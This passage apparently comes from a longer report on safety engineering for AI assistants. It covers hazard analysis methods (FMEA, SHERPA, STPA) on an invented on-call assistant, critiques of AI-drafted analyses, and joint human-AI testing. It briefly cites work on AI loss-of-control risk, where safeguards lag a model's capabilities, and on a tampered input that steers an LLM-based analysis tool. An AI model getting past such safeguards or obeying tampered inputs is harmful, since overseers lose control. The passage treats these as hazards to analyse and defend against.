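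Job cuts are another possible cause. Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their teams were handling more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs. Amazon disputes this claim. Roytburg reports cuts of about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and 16,000 in January. This would be a clear example of the law of stretched systems if AI had made the cuts possible, but Amazon's chief executive also attributed the October round to "culture". The engineers' claim would be easy to test with monthly counts of urgent incidents per engineer before and after each round.

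### Whether AI developers are repeating past disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building AI are in the same position as NASA before Challenger. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove their case.
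- **False assurance** comes from treating past success as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** arises when the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- **Weakened oversight** results when regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate. At Boeing, the company's own employees did much of the certification work for the US aviation regulator.

The paper finds all four mechanisms at AI developers today. It cites competition between companies, safety researchers who resigned, and scaling policies that the same companies write, apply and enforce. These mechanisms could also affect a hospital or cloud company that uses AI.

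Barkett and colleagues chose only cases that ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how much the four mechanisms raise the risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, ten have a disaster, and all ten showed the mechanisms beforehand. If 900 of the other 990 showed them too, the mechanisms raise the risk of disaster only from 1% to 1.1% (10 out of 910). If just 90 of the others showed them, the risk rises to 10% (10 out of 100). A researcher who studies only the ten disasters cannot tell which of these is true.

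Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases establish how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure", and that consistency with the pattern is not proof. But in the abstract they make the stronger claim that these organisations are predisposed to drift toward failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in all five industries it covered, from rail to healthcare. This supports the claim that the pattern is widespread, but a widespread pattern is less useful for predicting which organisation will have a disaster.

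The paper's comparison between the cases is also partly inconsistent. It presents the four mechanisms as common to all three disasters, but then argues that AI is more dangerous because mechanisms that "appeared singly" in the past now appear together.

The paper proposes a test that could prove its claim wrong. Researchers would compare successive versions of AI companies' safety policies. The changes should follow new safety information if companies are learning, or moves by competitors if they are normalising risk. An operations team could test its own rules the same way, by noting whether new test results or a deadline came before each decision to relax a check.

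### High-reliability organisations

The rival view comes from researchers who studied organisations that seemed to avoid this drift. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, examined US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. All did hazardous work under constant pressure with very few serious accidents, and the researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

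On a carrier, several people watch the same landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations. In one well-known story, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation. This encouraged others to report mistakes, even ones that would interrupt the ship's work. An organisation like this would have treated the quiet year in the pharmacy example as a reason to test the remaining checks, perhaps with planted errors.

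This research has the same weakness as Barkett and colleagues' paper, in reverse. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its work doesn't show how many others had the same practices and still had accidents. Organisations with good records can also have had narrow escapes. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons programme, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long series of close calls. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he concluded that Perrow's theory of normal accidents explained this history better than the Berkeley view did. A supporter of the Berkeley view could answer that the defences worked each time.

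Cost is a further obstacle. A software company that leaves its saved hours unfilled may fall behind a competitor that fills them with more work, whereas a navy can pay several people to watch one landing without losing customers. For a similar purpose but at lower cost, He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go without human review.

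The two views also predict different uses of the time an assistant saves. If Woods is right, nearly all of it will go into more work or smaller teams. If some organisations can stay highly reliable, they will put a noticeable share into checks, practice and spare staff, and should have fewer serious incidents than similar organisations that don't. Researchers could test this by recording how several hospitals or software companies use the saved time from the day each introduces an assistant, before anyone knows which will have an accident.

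## Hazard analysis before deployment

In a hazard analysis, engineers look for circumstances that could lead to harm, then write requirements to prevent them. To find latent conditions before an AI assistant is deployed, they have to predict how people will work with it. The main difficulty is that they can't observe this work yet. For example, on-call engineers who now read raw alerts may read the assistant's summaries instead once it is deployed.

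### Work that nobody can observe yet

David Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem in a 2000 paper on anticipating the effects of technological change. Designers can study only current work, but new technology changes the work, the skills that count as expertise and the ways things go wrong. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, faced this difficulty when they designed decision support for human spaceflight. They list four weaknesses that Woods and Dekker found in plans for future work:

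- different people imagine different versions of the future work;
- each version leaves out much of what the work will involve;
- a version may contradict what research has found about such changes;
- advocates expect the consequences they predicted and no others.

A plan that reads "the assistant will sort the alerts and engineers will handle the rest" could have all of these weaknesses. The manager may expect the engineers to have free time, while the engineers may expect to be woken only for the worst problems. The plan also doesn't specify who reviews the alerts the assistant set aside.

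Plans to deploy an assistant usually assume that a machine can take over a person's task while everything else stays the same. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) calls this assumption the "Substitution Myth". A new machine changes people's roles, and they adapt to it, partly by working around its faults. Their workarounds hide those faults from the designers, who blame human error when a workaround fails. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) concludes that designers cannot divide a job by listing what people do better and what machines do better. Such a list might assign reading alerts to the assistant and judgement to the engineer, but her judgement depends partly on what she notices while reading them.

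The word "myth" slightly overstates the point, since a program that renews security certificates overnight probably doesn't change the engineers' other work much. The warning applies best to assistants that come between people and information they used to see for themselves.

Evidence that a system is safe in one workplace may not apply in another. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing presented a subsystem's success in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version had key differences that nobody explained to its pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Similarly, an assistant's good results at one hospital are better evidence about the software than about how nurses elsewhere will use it.

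Miller and Feigh advise designers to start from the work rather than the technology. They cite an automated air traffic control system that never entered service after 14 years and $5 billion, and blame a narrow focus on technology. They suggest identifying the constraints that will apply whatever tool people use, such as the delay in radio messages between Earth and Mars. For an on-call team, these might include how long a database takes to start and how many engineers are awake at 3 a.m. The advice is sensible, but a single case study cannot show that projects that start from the work succeed more often.

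Aviation gives a reason to put effort into hazard analysis. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard. They consider good safety requirements extremely difficult to write, and hazard analysis even harder.

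### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, examines a system part by part. For each part, the team lists the ways it could fail, the effect of each failure, and the means of noticing it. The team then scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

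A high detection score means people would probably not notice the failure in time. The table shows invented scores for an assistant that handles alerts and restarts services.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops receiving alerts | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| The assistant mutes the only alert about a serious fault | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
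| A restart permanently erases records | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| A summary arrives two minutes late | 3 | 8 | 3 | 72 |

The detection score makes FMEA useful for latent conditions. In this example, a lost alert feed and a wrongly muted alert are equally severe and frequent, but a heartbeat test would reveal the lost feed within minutes. The muted alert might stay hidden until the fault does damage, so it gets a much higher risk priority number.

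Multiplying the scores is less convincing, because it ranks a late summary above the permanent loss of records. The scores are only rankings, so a failure with an occurrence score of 8 doesn't necessarily happen twice as often as one scored 4. In 2019, the car industry's joint handbook replaced the multiplied score with a priority table that gives severity the most weight.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works best when parts break in known ways. A maintenance team has years of records on how often a pump fails, but an assistant's rate of wrongly muted alerts depends on which alerts it receives and may change with the next version. Analysts also usually consider one failure at a time and assume everything else works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tradition suits systems with fixed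 behaviour and may miss accidents in which no component fails, the kind central to Leveson's theory.

A careful team can list "restarts a healthy service" as a failure mode on an FMEA form. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's control loops, to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Their 2019 case study did not involve an AI operations assistant, but it suggests that the analysts' skill can matter as much as the method they use.

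### Predicting errors with SHERPA

David Embrey's 1986 Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) examines a task instead of a machine. The analyst breaks the task into steps and classifies each one, for example as an action, a check or a communication. Each class has a standard list of possible errors. For a check, these include omitting it, doing only part of it and checking the wrong thing. For each plausible error, the analyst records the consequence, any later step that would correct it, how likely and serious it is, and a remedy.

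Suppose one step is "the engineer reviews the alerts that the assistant muted overnight". She could plausibly read only the first page of 300 alerts, approve the rest, and miss a failing disk that no later step would catch. One remedy is to group the alerts by machine, so that 280 repeats from a single server take up one line.

Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by the consultant Dominic Furniss, extends SHERPA to teams of people and AI agents. In his example, an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. When an AI system takes over the monitoring and adjustment, the three steps become seven, and people do four of them. They review the recommendation, confirm or override it, monitor the result and approve the log. People therefore have more checks to do than before, and each one can go wrong.

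Furniss would have analysts look for errors by the AI, problems in how people and the AI interact, and faults in the overall design. He adds questions about conditions that affect performance, such as how often people have to intervene and how hard it is to take over.

His most useful advice is to study how people really work before mapping the new system. During research in intensive care, he learned that nurses sometimes gave urgent medicines without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, but experienced nurses judged that giving some of these drugs was safer than waiting. An AI system built on the official rules might have blocked these doses. The researchers considered letting nurses record the dose and flag it for a doctor's immediate review, but the nurses said nobody could build this openly because managers would suppress the practice if they heard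 of it. An analyst who only reads procedures or only interviews managers would miss the hazard.

Furniss offers no test data, so it is unknown whether teams that use his extended lists predict more of the errors that later occur. SHERPA also needs a fairly predictable sequence of steps, so it suits a task like restarting a server but not diagnosing an unfamiliar outage.

### STPA on an on-call assistant

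To see how STPA works, suppose a company passes electronic prescriptions from doctors to pharmacies and has one engineer on call each night. The company plans to introduce an assistant that can mute alerts, restart services and wake the engineer.

The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes the company wants to prevent. Here they are that a patient goes without medicine and that the company loses prescription records. The team then lists hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss:

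- prescriptions are not getting through, and nobody who could repair the service knows;
- a service restarts while it holds prescriptions it has not saved;
- nobody on call can run the service by hand.

A hazard does not always cause a loss. If prescriptions stop for ten minutes at night, perhaps no patient needs one. The company can control how long the service fails without anyone knowing, but not when patients fall ill.

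Next, the team draws the control structure, which sets out who gives commands and what information each controller receives.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Mutes alerts, restarts services, wakes the engineer | All alerts and health checks |
| On-call engineer | Restarts services, overrides the assistant | Unmuted alerts and the assistant's summaries |
| Manager | Sets the rota, the training and the assistant's rules | A monthly count of night calls and outages |

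One weakness is already visible. The engineer is supposed to supervise the assistant, but the assistant controls most of what she sees.

The team then considers each command under the four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Muting an alert | Restarting a service |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it creates a hazard | The alert is the only sign of a fault | The service is healthy but busy |
| Withheld when needed | Hundreds of repeats bury an important alert | The service has frozen |
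| Given too early, too late or out of order | The mute starts before the engineer has seen the alert | The service starts before its database is ready |
| Kept up too long or stopped too soon | The mute continues after maintenance has finished | Does not apply, because a restart is a single command |

Each entry is a hazardous command, but the table gives no reason why anyone would issue it. Causal scenarios supply the reasons.

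In one scenario, no component fails. The delivery service can handle 100 prescriptions a minute, and 80 normally arrive. A busy half-hour leaves 600 waiting. Left alone, the service would clear them in 30 minutes. But three rules apply:

- An alert starts when prescriptions wait more than two minutes, and wakes the engineer if it lasts ten.
- The assistant restarts any service whose alert has lasted five minutes.
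- A restart takes four minutes and resets the alert's timer, so that planned maintenance doesn't wake anyone.

The service now alternates between working for five minutes and restarting for four. It delivers about 56 prescriptions a minute on average while 80 arrive, so the queue grows by about 24 a minute. After two hours, roughly 3,500 prescriptions are waiting. The alert never lasts ten minutes, so it hasn't woken the engineer. Without the assistant, the alert would have woken her for a queue that was clearing by itself. The company bought the assistant to prevent needless wake-ups like that.

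The service, the alert and the assistant all followed their specifications, so a team that tested them separately would have passed all three. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that machine learning researchers mostly evaluate models in isolation, and usually only for accuracy. A more accurate model might recognise that the service was only busy, but the reset timer would still hide the next fault that recurs after a restart.

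Another scenario involves staffing and training. Night calls fall from 40 a month to five, so the manager asks one engineer to cover a second team's services. One night, the assistant correctly wakes her about a service she has never restarted. She starts it before its database is ready, and it loads an incomplete list of pharmacies. The manager had assumed that few calls meant an easy rota because the monthly report showed the number of calls but not whether engineers were prepared to handle them.

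In another scenario, the mute outlasts the maintenance. The engineer mutes the database alerts for an hour, finishes the work in 20 minutes and goes to bed. For the next 40 minutes, the assistant still attributes any database alert to the maintenance.

The team turns these scenarios into requirements that it can test.

| Requirement | Test before deployment |
|---|---|
| The alert timer keeps running through restarts | Overload a copy of the service and check that the engineer's phone rings after ten minutes |
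| The assistant restarts a service at most once an hour, then wakes the engineer | Cause the same fault twice |
| A mute ends when maintenance ends, and nobody can mute the alert for undelivered prescriptions | Finish maintenance early and stop deliveries |
| Every engineer on the rota can restart each service it covers | Have each of them do it by hand on a copy |

Only the rule on restarts and part of the rule on mutes concern the assistant itself. The timer belongs to the alert program, and the rota belongs to the manager. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm. A team that drew the boundary that way here would have missed the rota.

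Each requirement can also create a hazard. If the assistant is allowed to restart a service only once an hour and the engineer sleeps through the call, the service stays down, so the team needs a second person to call. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers add the system to address one hazard, then have to analyse it for new ones, and they repeat the process until the requirements stop changing.

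### STPA in recent work on AI

Recent applications of STPA to AI show that the method is usable, but not how well it works. Barrett and colleagues provide prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI, and demonstrate them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They cover only a simple control loop during normal operation, and leave systems with several agents, or with a person and an AI sharing control, for later work. That seems to exclude the on-call example, in which both the engineer and the assistant can restart a service.

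*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI models and concentrates on the hazard that safeguards no longer match a model's capabilities and autonomy. It requires that safeguards always match or exceed both, and that the system detect any shortfall and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The first requirement is hard to verify because nobody has a complete measure of a model's capabilities. Detecting a shortfall is more practical for permissions than for capabilities. The company in the example could check every night whether the assistant has gained a command that the analysis did not cover.

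*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use language models for hazard analysis. The controllers it examines include the language model, the program that validates the output and an on-call engineer. The hazards it finds include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. It finds these with the usual four types of unsafe control action, so its novelty is the choice of system to analyse, although it presents them as hazards that classical STPA never raises.

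None of these papers measures how many hazards STPA finds that another method would miss, and no published study seems to have compared FMEA, SHERPA and STPA on the same AI assistant. The on-call example can't show which method is better, because anyone who invents an example can choose hazards that suit a favourite method. A fair comparison would have separate teams each apply one method to the same plans, then check their hazard lists against what later went wrong in use.

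### When AI drafts the analysis

A language model can draft an STPA table in minutes, a task that otherwise takes hours. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%. The paper argues that such a draft can make the final analysis worse by narrowing what reviewing engineers look for. The "shadow" in the title refers to the hazards that nobody considers as a result.

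Siddique describes four mechanisms, with a care robot for elderly people as the running example:

- The draft sets the categories. If it lists mechanical failures and collisions, engineers think of more of those and may overlook a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warnings.
- Engineers spend most of their time checking what the draft contains, because that is a bounded task with visible progress.
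- They doubt a hazard they thought of themselves if the AI did not list it.
- Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and shorten the schedule.

The formal model turns these mechanisms into numbers. Let *a* be the share of hazards the AI finds, *h* the share an engineer finds alone, and *r* the share of the engineer's ability that survives all four mechanisms. If one engineer reviews the AI's draft, together they find

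a + (1 − a) × r × h.

Siddique sets *a*, the share of hazards the AI finds, at 65% and *h*, the share the engineer would find alone, at 85%. The draft's categories leave 80% of the engineer's ability, the time spent on checking leaves 30% of that, self-doubt leaves 70%, and the shorter schedule leaves 60%. Multiplying these gives *r*, the share of the engineer's ability that remains, as about 10%. The engineer then finds fewer than 9% of the hazards the AI missed, so the pair finds 68% of all hazards, 17 percentage points fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

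The model compares this with three other ways of working.

| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer analyses, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer analyses first, AI then suggests additions | 90% |

The comparison is not entirely fair because the separate analyses involve three engineers, while only one reviews the AI's draft. With one engineer in each arrangement, Siddique's formulas give 84% for separate work, slightly below the figure for an engineer working alone. With three reviewers instead of one, the figure for the AI-first arrangement rises from 68% to 73%.

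Siddique writes that a shorter schedule would also affect an engineer who works first, but leaves this out of the 90%, and this omission matters even more. If the engineer's own share falls by the same 40%, to 51%, the formula gives 67%, which is no better than letting the AI draft first. The advantage of working first therefore depends on managers leaving enough time for it.

Siddique also makes an arithmetic error in stating that the AI-first arrangement avoids a loss if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards. The paper's own formula gives a threshold of about 84%.

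Siddique acknowledges that the model's values are illustrative and "not empirically measured in safety engineering workflows". Some are probably too pessimistic. In the model, an engineer with 40% less time finds 40% fewer hazards, but people tend to find the obvious ones early, so the last hours of an analysis usually add less than the first.

The studies of AI-drafted analyses that Siddique cites mostly assess the drafts, not their effect on reviewers. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a language model's responses. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT produced for an STPA. Qi and colleagues tested four models on hazard and operability studies, a method from the chemical industry, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced were valid. These results show that drafts need review,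 but a poor draft could just as easily make reviewers more alert as narrow their search.

One experiment in the paper does concern the effect on people. Among 758 consultants, those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The breast screening study described earlier is perhaps a closer comparison, because its readers were also looking for something the AI had missed. They kept about 55% of their unaided detection rate for those cancers. With 55% instead of 10% in the formula, the engineer and the AI find 81% of hazards, a loss of four points instead of 17. Mammograms are very different from hazard tables, so this number is only a rough guide.

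Siddique's central suspicion is therefore plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. In the meantime, engineers can take the simple precaution of writing their own hazard list before they open the AI's, and recording who or what proposed each hazard. An independent assessor needs that record because a thorough analysis can look identical to a lightly edited AI draft.

### Unknown hazards, effort and outdated analyses

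No method can confirm that a list of hazards is complete. According to the National Academies, a key challenge is that designers can't easily anticipate how something new will enter a system's surroundings. Even a team that worries about the right subject can miss the hazard. Kroll and colleagues describe a model for allocating health care whose developers were explicitly concerned about bias but used past spending to measure how ill patients were. In the United States, less money goes to Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

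A team can estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two groups search separately. Suppose one group finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second group has found 18 of the first group's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 40 in total. Together the groups have found 36, so about four are missing. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely if both started from the same AI draft.

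Time also limits the analysis. An assistant with 20 commands, four types of unsafe control action and ten operating situations gives 800 combinations. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 67 hours, before anyone writes a scenario. Most teams will have to choose which combinations to review, and it makes sense to begin with commands that nobody can reverse and those that hide information from people. A small company may manage only an afternoon on a single question, such as what happens if the assistant mutes the wrong alert. That is much better than nothing, but the company shouldn't call it a full hazard analysis.

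Analyses also go out of date. The one for the on-call assistant assumes a particular model version, a set of commands, a rota and a normal rate of 80 prescriptions a minute. Any of these may change within months, and the people who wrote the analysis may never hear about a change to the rota. The team can record each assumption beside the requirement that depends on it, with a measurement that would reveal a change and the name of someone who checks it. If the normal rate reaches 95 a minute, clearing a queue of 600 will take two hours instead of 30 minutes, and the team should reopen the analysis even if nothing has gone wrong.

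## Testing people and assistant together

A hazard analysis predicts how people will work with an assistant, and a team can check many of these predictions before deployment by having people use the assistant on test cases. These tests are worth running even if the assistant has scored well on past cases and the staff are good at their jobs, because separate measurements of each are a poor guide to how well the staff will do with the assistant.

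### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose an assistant diagnoses 80 of 100 faults correctly and an engineer working alone diagnoses 70. If they never get the same fault wrong, both are right on 50 faults and they disagree on the other 50. With the assistant's help, the engineer would get all 100 right by always choosing the better answer, but only 50 by always choosing the worse one. The two individual scores are therefore consistent with almost any joint result between 50% and 100%.

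How well an engineer and an assistant perform together depends on how much their errors overlap and how well the engineer judges when to trust the assistant. An accuracy score doesn't measure either of these. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes both in its model.

In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was 66% accurate, but their confidence ratings differed in how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The more clearly the ratings distinguished them, the more likely participants were to outperform both the AI and their own unaided first answers. A buyer who compared these AIs only on accuracy would have missed this difference.

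*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference overall. This is consistent with the *Beyond Accuracy* result, since a confidence rating can only help if it is informative.

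One set of experiments in their review used an AI that was 73% accurate on two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. When classifying bird photographs, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

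The gap can be much larger with a chatbot, because the user also has to describe the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), when three language models received complete written medical scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people who used their normal methods, mostly internet searches, did better. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't use the correct suggestions they received.

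The participants were lay people using older models, so nurses or engineers with current models may do much better. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with simulated users, played by a language model. The simulated users scored higher than the real ones, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly, so a team can't count on simulated users as a substitute for recruiting people.

### The Ohio State experiment

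Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran one of the largest experiments on how good and bad predictions affect the people who receive them, published in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases in a simulated remote-monitoring task and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

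Every case included a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The participants worked under four conditions:

- without AI;
- with an AI prediction, a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data on the display;
- with both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

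A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers, judging by the caption to their chart, measured how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other patients. If participants without AI rated emergencies at 7 on average and other patients at 3, the gap would be four points. A 60% improvement would widen it to 6.4 points, a 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would mean that participants worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

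Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results, even though the annotations sometimes highlighted data that contradicted the prediction, which should have given participants a reason to doubt it. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

Participants working without the AI easily handled some cases on which it did badly, but they consistently misjudged these cases when shown a misleading AI prediction. Anyone who had tested the participants and the AI separately would have expected the participants to correct the AI's errors.

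An average would also have hidden the problem. Suppose an AI's predictions are as good as the best in the experiment for 90% of patients and as misleading as the worst for the other 10%. If we take the middle of each range, performance improves by about 43% on average (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the AI, even though its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in 10% of patients.

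Most of the participants were students, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced staff. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how nurses in general would respond. The task was also simpler than work on a ward. A nurse who doubts a prediction at work can examine the patient or ask a colleague, and the participants could do neither. But they also had no other patients to look after, and a busy nurse might check the predictions even less.

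The small number of cases is a less obvious limit. The experiment's thousands of ratings all concern the same ten patients, and the predictions were badly misleading for only some of them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how these people reacted to these cases than about how large the loss would be with other patients.

More experienced people have resisted bad advice in a comparable experiment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex cases of a kind the AI was known to handle badly. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the AI would have produced the best choice in 31.8%. They therefore corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but this comparison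 doesn't show whether they did better than they would have without advice. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions.

The two experiments together show that it is risky to assume either that staff will catch an assistant's errors or that they won't, so an organisation has to test its own staff.

### A procedure for a joint test

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their approach joint activity testing. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring how people and machine perform together as the challenge increases. An on-call team could turn the idea into a procedure with five steps:

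1. Collect cases from past incidents, from the hazard analysis and from the assistant's known errors.
2. Sort them by whether the assistant's advice is right, mediocre or badly wrong.
3. Have half the engineers do each case with the assistant and the other half do it without, then swap the groups for the next case. No engineer sees a case twice.
4. Record each diagnosis, how long it took, and whether the engineer noticed the assistant's error and recovered from it.
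5. Report each group of cases separately before calculating an average.

The table shows invented results for such a test.

| Assistant's advice | Share of ordinary work | Correct without assistant | Correct with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Mediocre | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| Badly wrong | 5% | 60% | 20% |

A test with equal numbers of each kind makes the assistant look harmful, because bad advice is much more common in the test than in ordinary work. In such a test, the engineers are right in 55% of cases with the assistant and 60% without it. When the results are weighted by the shares in the table, the engineers are right in 78% of cases with the assistant, 18 points more than without it.

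The team still has to decide whether the improvement is worth the loss. In 100 ordinary cases, the assistant adds 20 correct diagnoses where its advice is right and prevents two where its advice is badly wrong. It does more harm than good only if each of those two errors is more than ten times as harmful as an ordinary one. That is unlikely for a slow web page, but quite possible if the assistant is most often wrong about faults that destroy data.

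As in the breast screening study, participants who see a high proportion of bad advice may become unusually suspicious. A team can reduce this problem by including plenty of cases with good advice and spreading the bad ones over several sessions, although this takes more of the engineers' time.

The team could make the test harder by repeating it with two incidents at once, then three. A sharp fall in performance between levels is a sign of brittleness. Morey and Rayo also want to extrapolate from the tested levels to untested situations. This can help a team decide what to test next, but performance that changes smoothly up to three incidents could still collapse at four.

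In the AI Frontiers article, the researchers call testing people and AI together the only reliable way to predict AI's effects at work, and report that every test they have run revealed significant vulnerabilities. They developed the method, and Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* promotes it to industry. If every assistant has vulnerabilities, the team needs to know how common and severe they are and whether staff can recover from them, because merely finding one cannot be a reason to reject an assistant. The researchers acknowledge that the tests are slow, expensive and require considerable expertise.

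### Silent trials

In a silent trial, an assistant runs on live data but nobody sees or acts on its output. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a Toronto trial of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to an unobstructed one. The AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection. On 523 images from new patients it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney.

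The new patients were younger, and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. Kwong and colleagues then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.84. After they retrained the model, the AUC was 0.92 in a second silent trial with 711 images.

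Doctors would soon have noticed a model that flagged every child, but a file format that reduced the AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 could have stayed hidden for much longer. A silent trial could find that fault too if it covered enough patients, and a longer trial can also reveal drift. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of silent predictions for 1,052 hospital admissions, with results calculated monthly.

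Nobody uses the assistant in a silent trial, so the trial can't expose latent conditions in how people work with it, such as automation bias or a manager's decision to cut staff. Researchers often neglect even to prepare for testing people and the assistant together. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published trials, most of which reported technical measures such as AUC, while relatively few discussed how people would interact with the system. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

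A silent trial is still a good source of material for a joint test because it records real errors the assistant made on local cases, which are more convincing than invented ones.

### Simulated emergencies

A simulation adds some of the pressure and information that a written case lacks. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes one in which physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin in a mock intensive care room. An experimenter played the bedside nurse and asked what fluids and drugs to give for the next hour. The physicians received recommendations from an AI, some safe and some unsafe. A simulation like this can show whether physicians will still act on unsafe advice when they have a patient to examine and a nurse waiting.

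Control rooms can use the same approach. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated plant with four groups of 23 participants and increasing levels of support. One group had no alarm filtering, and the group with the most support also had an AI system. Adding support in steps helps researchers separate the AI's effect from that of better alarms, which they could not do by comparing only the best- and worst-equipped groups. However, the participants' mean age was 25, so few can have had the decades of experience that some operators have.

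A simulation can expose a missing procedure, an alarm that nobody hears or a team that doesn't know how to switch the assistant off. It is much less likely to expose inattention, because participants know that something is about to happen, whereas an operator who has used a reliable assistant for many uneventful months does not. Unannounced exercises reduce this difference, but they are hard to arrange safely in a working hospital.

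### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break something, such as a data feed, and observe how the rest of the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Chaos engineering, the practice of injecting faults into live systems, began at Netflix, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026).

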